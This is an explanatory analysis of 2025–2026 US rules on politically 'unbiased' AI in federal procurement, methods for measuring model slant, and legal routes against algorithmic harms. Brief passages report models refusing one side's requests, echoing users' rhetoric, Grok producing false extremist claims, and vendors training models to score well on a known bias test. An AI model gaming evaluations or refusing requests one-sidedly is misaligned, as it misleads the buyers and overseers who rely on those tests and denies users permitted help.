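Trump gave OMB 120 days to issue instructions. Vought signed OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memo restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, the word "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order. The article compares the memo's approach to how the government would treat any high-risk contract.

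The memo covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt too, but agencies should check them against the principles before use. For image and voice generators, agencies are to use the memo as a guide where practicable.

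Most of the memo concerns what vendors have to disclose:

| Level | When it applies | What the agency requests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every purchase | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores; guides for users; a way to report outputs that violate the principles |
| Enhanced | When the agency decides that its planned use calls for more | System prompts and training steps that affect accuracy; content filters; the methods and results of bias tests; training done abroad and changes made for foreign regulators; changes by a reseller; tools for controlling and comparing outputs |

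Vought suggests agencies may need extra documents for chatbots the public uses, so the benefits agency would have good reason to ask for the enhanced set. He considers truth-seeking more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. He also says agencies should, where practicable, avoid making vendors disclose model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output.

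Agencies have had to include terms on the principles in every solicitation since 11 December 2025. They should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director of OMB decides otherwise. Trump's order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy compliant models after that, but without OMB's instructions on how to check them.

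A single slanted answer would not end a contract. Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Trump's order first gives the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the vendor pays for removing the model. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a member of the public who gets a slanted answer cannot sue under it.

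Agencies turn these instructions into contract language, and some have been more precise than OMB. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, includes a clause that bars a system's default answers from consistently favouring or opposing any party, ideology or viewpoint. Vendors must test for demographic as well as ideological bias and recheck their systems every year. If a vendor does not fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department is still working out how the policy should apply to research.

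### The GSA clause

GSA's contract language covers more agencies than any one department's, because many agencies buy through GSA. GSA released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, soon after the government's break with Anthropic. A revised draft followed on 17 June, and a final version took effect on 19 October.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | October version |
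|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | "Ensure" compliance | Make "reasonable efforts" |
| Truth-seeking | Included | Included | Included |
| Ideological neutrality | Included, with DEI as the example | Included, without DEI | Mostly dropped |
| Government tests | At any time, on benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must disclose them if it penalises a vendor for bias | At any time the government chooses to use its right to test |
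| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than Trump's order in one respect. It had no exception for judgments that the user had prompted or could see, so read literally, the ban could have covered a partisan speech that an official had asked for. GSA also wanted a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that GSA removed both terms in June. The June draft also made the neutrality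 requirement harder to satisfy, because a vendor would have had to ensure that nobody introduced ideological dogma through the choice of training data, later training, reference documents or system prompts.

Vendors objected that they could not promise neutrality. Many of them resell another company's model, and a model can give different answers to the same question. A coalition of contractors wrote that its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, a trade group for software companies, called the requirement infeasible. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule and argued that GSA had no authority to issue a government-wide rule.

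GSA gave way on most of this. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the October version requires a vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone. Vendors must still document, on request, how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", but the clause no longer lists those principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

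The truth-seeking principle is most of what remains, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend the model at any time. A vendor that had made every reasonable effort to be accurate could therefore lose federal use of its model because an official disliked its political content. If an agency cancelled a $2 million order for cause and spent $800,000 removing the model, the vendor would owe at most $500,000 under the cap on costs.

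According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot or another product in which a language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA cannot exempt other agencies from Trump's order, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own neutrality terms.

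### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its purchasing guidance on 20 October, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy, told the military services that compliance with the principles is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). He supplied three templates. The office that needs a model uses the first to choose which disclosures to request. The second contains instructions for bidders on the documents they must submit, and the third provides contract language. Staff may adapt all three to the risk of each purchase, so two commands buying the same model could ask for different evidence.

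### How to measure political slant

In the most common laboratory method, paired prompts, a tester gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. The tester checks whether the model puts equal effort into both answers, neither of which needs to be neutral. Vought mentions prompt pairs in M-26-04 as one kind of bias test that an agency can ask a vendor about.

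Suppose the benefits agency tries 100 such pairs on its chatbot, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers equally good | 74 |
| Left-leaning request got the better answer | 11 |
| Right-leaning request got the better answer | 3 |
| Model refused only the right-leaning request | 10 |
| Model refused only the left-leaning request | 2 |

The refusal gap is the difference between the two refusal rates, here 10% − 2% = 8 percentage points. If each of the 12 refusals had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

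The chatbot was even-handed in 74% of all pairs. A vendor could leave out the pairs with a refusal and report 74 of 88, or 84%. Neither figure shows the direction of the slant, so the agency also has to compare the 21 pairs in which the left-leaning request did better with the 5 in which the right-leaning one did, a net difference of 16 points. The refusal gap can also mislead on its own, because a chatbot that refused every political question would have a gap of zero.

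The agency could also have people rate the chatbot's answers. It could show them to 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, without naming the model, and ask for ratings from −2 (far to the left) to +2 (far to the right). Suppose Democrats give an average of 0 and Republicans −0.6. If the two parties are weighted equally, the overall average is −0.3. If 70% of the raters had been Democrats, it would have been −0.18, so testers have to fix the mix of raters in advance. The ratings are stronger evidence of a slant when both parties notice it than when only opponents do. But they measure how slanted an answer seems, and a correct answer about a disputed fact can seem slanted to many people.

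### Results from laboratories and researchers

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 generally stayed neutral when a prompt was balanced or only slightly partisan. Moderate bias appeared mainly with emotionally charged prompts, where the model sometimes gave personal opinions, framed an issue from one side or amplified the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in two earlier models, and the gap seemed smaller in GPT-5. This does not prove that GPT-5 leans left in ordinary use, since a model that echoes its users will give liberal-sounding answers mostly to liberal users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* covers only text answers, not web searches, where the choice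 of sources could also introduce bias.

Anthropic has published results from paired prompts for each of its models since February 2025. In November 2025 it automated the test and ran it on competitors' models too, with a Claude model as the grader. OpenAI's GPT-5 then regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The same answers can therefore earn a vendor different scores depending on which model grades them.

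Researchers outside the companies have mostly measured where a model stands politically rather than whether it treats both sides alike. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews this work and finds that most leading models lean mildly to strongly left, especially on polarised topics. It also criticises much of the evidence because many studies used multiple-choice political questionnaires, which are a poor guide to what a model writes in a conversation. The paper still accepts the finding because so many studies agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share this flaw.

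The Political Compass Test, which places people on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis, is one such questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines how much a model's position on it depends on the language, the wording of the instructions and other details of the test. One of its hypotheses is that small models often land near the center because they barely respond to the content of the questions. This could mislead a buyer, since a model that answered at random would also average near the center and might look neutral.

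Other researchers have looked for better yardsticks:

- Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, ask models how they would vote on motions that real parliaments have decided, then place the models and the parties on the same map.
- *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four families of models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets, and measured how closely each summary resembled coverage of the same events on the left and the right. Gemini's summaries were the closest to both sides, which the researchers took as a sign that it summarises well.

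The methods can give different results for the same model because they measure different things. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a tax cut, and so do well on paired prompts, yet oppose the cut whenever a questionnaire forces it to choose. The essays matter more if the agency is buying a tool to draft arguments on request. If the public might ask the chatbot for an opinion, the agency should also check whether it gives one.

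Vendors can also train for a known test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small Llama model more even-handed using 3,240 new prompt pairs written in the categories of Anthropic's published test. Such training might produce real improvement, or it might only teach a model to do well on that kind of prompt. This is a good reason for the government to keep some of its benchmarks secret, although a vendor can't challenge a test it has never seen. GSA's June compromise, under which the government would disclose the test when it penalised a vendor for bias, dealt fairly with both concerns.

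### Whether neutrality can be defined

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged when it published its test that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to evaluate models for bias, but she told Will that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could call any content they dislike ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, raises a technical objection in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). She argues that a language model reproduces patterns in its training data, so the views that appear most often in the data will also appear most often in its output,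 whether or not they are accurate.

The Energy Department's definition partly addresses these objections. An agency can test whether a model treats opposing requests alike, and whether it adds opinions the user didn't request, without deciding which views are correct. Such tests work well for questions like whether benefits should be larger, where the parties mainly disagree about values.

It works badly when the parties disagree about facts. If one party holds a false belief, a truthful model's answers will contradict it and so favor the other party. The two principles then conflict, and Trump did not say which takes priority. His list of DEI concepts creates a similar problem. Suppose someone asks the benefits agency's chatbot why its fraud model wrongly flags more honest claimants in group B. An accurate answer might be that investigators with unconscious prejudices marked too many of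 group B's past claims as fraud. The exception for judgments that the user prompts probably protects this answer, but a cautious vendor might train the chatbot to avoid the subject.

### Whether the order favors a viewpoint

Critics can point to a good deal of evidence that the order singles out one side's ideas, which a neutral rule against ideology would not usually do. DEI is Trump's only example of a dogma, and conservatives complain about all three of the failures he describes. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

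The administration can reasonably reply that "ideological dogmas" covers dogmas of the right too, and that OMB, GSA and the Energy Department have all since written versions without the reference to DEI. It can also reply that if most models lean left, as many studies have found, even a neutral rule would apply more often to left-leaning slant. One critic, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Will that the final GSA clause has "less opportunity for political weaponization", though he thinks an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

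The administration's treatment of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, tests the first reply. Hickok's group and others warned OMB that buying or using Grok violated the order. They cited outputs containing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparent doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. These are failures of truth-seeking as well as neutrality. By March 2026 the administration had nevertheless expanded its use of Grok, including on the Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil.

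### The government as a buyer and the First Amendment

A buyer can normally specify what it wants. A benefits agency's chatbot, for example, communicates with the public on the agency's behalf, and no vendor has a constitutional right to supply one that promotes a political party. The Supreme Court took a similar view of public funding in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it let the government fund family planning services on the condition that the funded projects not counsel patients about abortion.

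The government has less freedom to use its money to control what people say outside the work it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement went beyond the funded work. Both cases concerned grants and subsidies, so a court might allow the government more control over a product it buys.

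Which precedent fits Trump's order depends on how far the order reaches into a vendor's other business. A term that covers only the chatbot on the agency's website resembles the condition in *Rust*. But agencies must buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and GSA's October clause covers how a vendor trains a model. Companies often sell the same underlying model to everyone, so a training requirement could change the answers that private customers get. A vendor could reduce this problem by giving the government a separate system prompt without changing the model. Vought lists such instructions among the controls an agency can ask about, but he doesn't make clear whether they would be enough for a model whose training was slanted.

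The Constitution also limits the government's motives. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for criticising officials. An agency could lawfully drop a chatbot that failed a fair test of neutrality, but it would risk violating the First Amendment if it ran the test only on models from companies whose executives had criticised the president. The power to suspend a model at any time, on criteria that GSA has not defined, would make a retaliatory motive easier to hide.

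### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the "repercussions" for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". In March 2026, Hickok found that the administration had not imposed any. Since then, no agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract under the principles. When the government cut off Anthropic, which Trump had called "woke", it relied mainly on supply chain laws rather than the principles.

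One reason is that many of the largest contracts are older than the rules. In September 2025, xAI agreed to provide Grok to agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. Agencies must add the principles to such contracts only where practicable or before extending them. Hickok wants the government to review all existing contracts now and suspend vendors that fail to comply.

She also objects that vendors largely evaluate themselves. OMB asks for their test results but does not require an independent evaluation, and the complaints channel it requires vendors to provide sends complaints to the vendor. She is only partly right about complaints, because Vought also told agencies to let their own staff report violations. That guarantee does not cover a member of the public who gets a slanted answer from the benefits agency's chatbot. GSA's October clause partly addresses her objection about testing,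 because agencies can now run their own tests on models they buy under it.

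## Who can enforce the rules

Only the government can act when a vendor breaches GSA's contract clause. Whether a rule is enforceable, and by whom, depends on four questions:

1. Does it impose a duty specific enough for someone to breach?
2. Can outsiders observe a breach?
3. Who can complain to a body that has the power to act?
4. What remedy follows if the complaint succeeds?

| Instrument | Duty | Can outsiders observe a breach? | Who can complain | Remedy |
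|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (Defense Department, on bias) | Vague | Seldom | Nobody outside the department | None |
| NIST framework | None, unless a law, memo or contract adds one | Only if the organisation publishes its tests | Nobody | None |
| OMB memo (M-25-21) | Yes, for agencies | Partly, through the AI inventories | OMB can press the agency; the public can only ask it to | The agency must stop using the system |
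| Contract clause (GSA) | Yes, for the vendor | The agency can, if it has a right to test | The agency | Suspension, termination, some costs |
| Regulation (the old Title VI rule on effects) | Yes, for recipients of federal money | With data on outcomes | Anyone could file a complaint, but only the department could enforce the rule | A settlement or loss of funding |
| Statute (Title VII) | Yes, for employers | Often only once a lawsuit opens the employer's files | The rejected applicant or the government | Back pay, an order to change the practice, sometimes damages |

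An instrument's legal rank is a poor guide to how enforceable it is. A contract clause ranks below an OMB memo, but a vendor that breaches the clause can quickly lose business. Homeland Security missed OMB's April deadline and kept using its main enforcement tools. Even a statute may be hard for the public to enforce. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to publish inventories, but it doesn't expressly let anyone sue over a missing one, and since *Sandoval*, courts have been reluctant to infer such a right.

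### The clause that creates no rights

Nearly every modern executive order ends with a disclaimer that it does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". Biden's Order 14110 and Trump's Order 14319 both include it, and Ronald Reagan put a version in his 1981 order on reviewing regulations. The disclaimer marks the order as a matter between the president and his staff. If an agency ignores the order, the president can discipline the agency, but a court will almost certainly dismiss a suit that rests on the order alone.

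The disclaimer does not protect officials' actions under an order from lawsuits. Anthropic could sue over Trump's directive to stop using its products because its claims were based on the Constitution and on statutes.

A claimant's lawyer might argue that an agency must follow its own published plan for complying with M-25-21. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that an agency must follow its own regulations, even if it was free not to adopt them. The argument would probably fail, because courts mostly apply *Accardi* to rules that an agency meant to be binding, and internal plans seldom qualify.

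### The routes open to a claimant

Suppose the federal benefits agency's fraud model gives an honest claimant in group B a score of 75. The agency freezes her monthly payment for 30 days, and she cannot pay her rent.

An **agency appeal** is usually the quickest way to challenge a decision. M-25-21 calls for human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate, and many benefit programs have their own hearing rights under statute or regulation. The reviewer will decide whether the claim is honest, so the claimant can win without anyone examining the model.

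The **Administrative Procedure Act** of 1946 lets people ask a federal court to set aside a final agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. She could argue that the agency never explained why a score of 70 justifies a freeze, or that it ignored its own evidence that about 70% of flagged claims are honest. But a temporary freeze may not count as a final action, and it will probably end before a judge hears the case. The act also doesn't allow damages, so a judge could order the agency to release her payment or stop using the threshold, but could not compensate her for an eviction. For some programs, including Social Security, Congress has set up a separate route to court.

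**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats benefits that a person already receives as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials cut off disability benefits before holding a hearing, and told judges to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far added safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

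The risk of a mistake counts against the fraud model, since an investigator could catch many of its errors by reading the file before payment stops. The agency's best reply is that the freeze is short and money paid to fraudsters is hard to recover.

A due process challenge can change a state's system as well as the challengers' own benefits. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their Medicaid budgets. The state had cut many of the budgets without adequate explanation. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, and the state later agreed to develop a new one.

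Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human review, and demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefits. When the state rechecked about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93%. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants pursue due process claims against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages from the agency under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million.

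The woman in group B could make the same due process arguments against a federal agency, but she would be very unlikely to get damages. The Supreme Court has almost eliminated suits for damages against federal officials who violate the Constitution, and state constitutions do not bind federal agencies.

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see many of the records that federal agencies keep about them and ask for corrections. Agencies must also keep records accurate enough "to assure fairness" when they use them to make decisions about people. If a mistyped income raised the score an agency gave someone, that person could have the income corrected but probably not the score, because courts distinguish facts from an agency's judgments. To win damages, the person would have to prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that they lost money as a result.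 Agencies can also exempt some investigative files from access.

A 1988 amendment to the act could help her more. When an agency compares its computer records with another agency's to check eligibility, it generally may not suspend a benefit until it has independently verified the match, notified the person and given her time to contest it. If the model flagged her because of such a comparison, the automatic freeze was probably illegal. The amendment does not apply if the model used only her claim file.

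None of these routes deals directly with the gap between groups A and B. A constitutional claim of racial discrimination requires proof of intent, and Title VI does not cover a federal agency's own programs. Her best chance would be to argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the agency acted arbitrarily because it knew of the gap and never considered it. That argument would be harder to make against an agency that had never counted its errors by group.

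### The evidence that survives

A claimant using any of these routes needs to know what the software did. Agencies must preserve federal records and may destroy them only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in 2026, sets out which AI materials count as records. That depends on circumstances such as whether the agency saved the material, shared it or relied on it in making a decision. Using an AI platform does not create a record by itself.

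| Material | Is it a federal record? |
|---|---|
| The score of 75, saved in her file and used to freeze the payment | Very likely |
| Past claims that the agency copied to train the model | Likely |
| A model that the agency built or paid a contractor to build | Yes |
| A commercial model that the agency uses unchanged | Probably not, although documents about the purchase are |
| A chatbot's summary of her file that an investigator read on screen but did not save | Unclear |
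| A log of prompts that an investigator kept only as a personal reminder | Probably not |

The unsaved summary is the most troubling item. If an investigator relied on it, the agency has a reason to treat it as a record. But the guidance also states that an agency has not necessarily "received" text on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude unless someone downloads or captures it. If the summary wrongly described a seasonal worker's income as concealed, the only trace of the mistake might be on the vendor's servers.

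Agencies may also delete an "intermediary" record once they have created the later record it led to. If the benefits agency put fraud scores in that category, it could delete a score after an investigator had written a decision letter. The claimant would then see the investigator's reasons but not the score that prompted the investigator to open her file. She could object that the National Archives requires agencies' record policies to protect the rights of people the government affects.

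Deletion would do even more damage to a study of group differences. Calculating the false positive rate for group B requires the scores of honest claims that the model did not flag, which an agency has little everyday reason to keep. The guidance does not cover evidence in litigation, so an agency that expects a lawsuit must still preserve relevant records.

### Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission

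Companies are not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act or, in most cases, the Constitution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer outside areas with their own statutes, such as jobs and housing. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

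In December 2023 the FTC applied this test to Rite Aid's face recognition. According to the FTC's complaint, the pharmacy chain ran the software in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without testing its accuracy, loaded it with poor-quality images and did not track how often its alerts were wrong. In one five-day period the software issued more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, all of them matches to the same image. Staff also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

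Besides the five-year ban, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. If the company used such a system again, it would have to test for errors, including errors linked to race or sex, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. These terms are stricter than anything in M-25-21. But the shoppers received no money, and they could not have brought the case themselves because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

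The commission's priorities have changed under President Trump. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, and in August 2026 it gave up disparate impact cases. On 1 July 2026 it proposed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners approved by two votes to none, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the commission's earlier AI cases had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

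Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the new theory, which holds that AI companies lead customers to believe, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems are designed to give the most accurate answers they can. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices", deceives its customers. It can avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

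Ordinary errors, which the FTC attributes to technical limits, are not deceptive on this theory. If a fraud model wrongly flags twice as many honest people in one group as in another, its developer has no problem under the proposed statement as long as nobody intended the gap. The developer might have a problem if it adjusted the model to narrow the gap and did not disclose the change. The proposal covers only deception, so the FTC has not formally abandoned the unfairness theory it used against Rite Aid. But a cautious company could reasonably conclude that leaving a disparity alone is now safer than fixing it without disclosing the change.

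The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, objected that models are never neutral, because developers always make choices about data and training. It argued that customers expect a product to comply with discrimination law, and that correcting for bias does not reduce accuracy. The last claim is too strong. Correcting a skewed sample often makes a model more accurate, but in the earlier example, a large penalty on the approval gap made the lender's model less accurate. A lender that sold such a model as the most accurate available would be misleading its customers.

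The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC is likely to answer that it would punish only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is convincing when a company promises neutrality and secretly does the opposite, but less so when the company made no such promise, because the FTC would then be relying on a claim it had inferred itself.

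### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by writing a statute on algorithmic discrimination. Democrats have introduced several, and none has become law.

| Bill | What it would require | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke) | Large companies assess the effects of software that they use for critical decisions, such as on jobs and credit, and send summaries to the FTC | The FTC and state attorneys general |
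| AI Civil Rights Act (Senator Edward Markey and Representative Clarke) | Companies may not use algorithms that discriminate or have an unjustified disparate impact, and must have independent auditors evaluate them | The FTC, state attorneys general and affected individuals |
| Eliminating BIAS Act (Senator Markey) | Agencies that use, fund or oversee AI have a civil rights office that works on algorithmic bias | Mainly Congress, through reports |

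The AI Civil Rights Act would change the answers to the four questions the most. Under the Act, an outside auditor would look for breaches, and the person harmed could sue even if the government did nothing. Wyden's bill would produce more information, but a large gap would not by itself make a company liable under it.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Reintroduced bills will have a better chance of passing, because Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. But Trump opposes disparate impact liability and could veto a bill that extends it to algorithms. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

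### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but it never enforced the law. The law covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could agree only to postpone it until June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

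| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management program | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Dropped |
| Information for people after an adverse decision | Required | Required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |

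Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people learn why a lender turned them down and correct mistakes in their files. If a Colorado insurer used the fraud model on its customers' claims, the 2024 act would have required it to look for the gap between groups A and B and take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. The 2026 act requires the insurer to tell customers why it rejected their claims, but not to assess how the model treats each group. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the loss of the testing requirements.

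The federal government made almost the opposite choice in M-25-21, which kept testing and impact assessments but dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Notice lets people complain, but each sees only their own case, whereas testing can reveal a pattern. However, people who don't know that software was involved have little reason to ask for the test results.

The new act does not replace existing discrimination law. Goodwin notes that developers and the companies that use their systems cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract. The act's broad definition covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

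The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only if the attorney general finishes his rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the attorney general and that businesses cannot plan around it.

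The Chamber also wants a narrower presumption about when software has "material influence" on a decision. This dispute in Colorado is similar to the federal one over "a principal basis", and companies, like agencies, have an incentive to say that a person really made the decision.

### The federal campaign against state laws

In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, Trump set out to stop states from regulating AI in ways he considers burdensome. He created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He said Colorado's law might force models to produce false results. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he has to rely on courts, agencies or Congress.

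xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, arguing that its 2024 AI act violated the First Amendment, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied equal protection. The United States joined the case on 24 April, the administration's first move in court against a state's AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

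The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection in two ways. First, the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which the department says pushes them to adjust their systems by race and sex. Second, it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The second argument is stronger, because a law that forbids a company from favoring one race but lets it favor another to increase diversity treats people differently on its face. The Supreme Court has never accepted the first argument, which would also threaten Title VII.

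The judge has not ruled on any of this. Three days after the United States joined the case, the judge approved terms that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had accepted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

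Suppose Weiser adopted the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI requested an injunction on 12 January and the judge ruled on 12 April. The act would have been in force since 1 January, but no company could ever be penalized under it for anything it did before 27 April. The docket showed no injunction request by mid-November. xAI will also have to rewrite much of its complaint, because legislators have repealed the duty of care it attacked. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a court refused xAI an injunction in a separate suit over California's training-data disclosure law, and that xAI appealed.

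**The FTC.** Trump's order gave the commission 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The commission responded with its July proposal, more than three months late. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argues that a state law is invalid if it requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado's revised act, and it warned that complying with that law could violate the FTC Act (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*).

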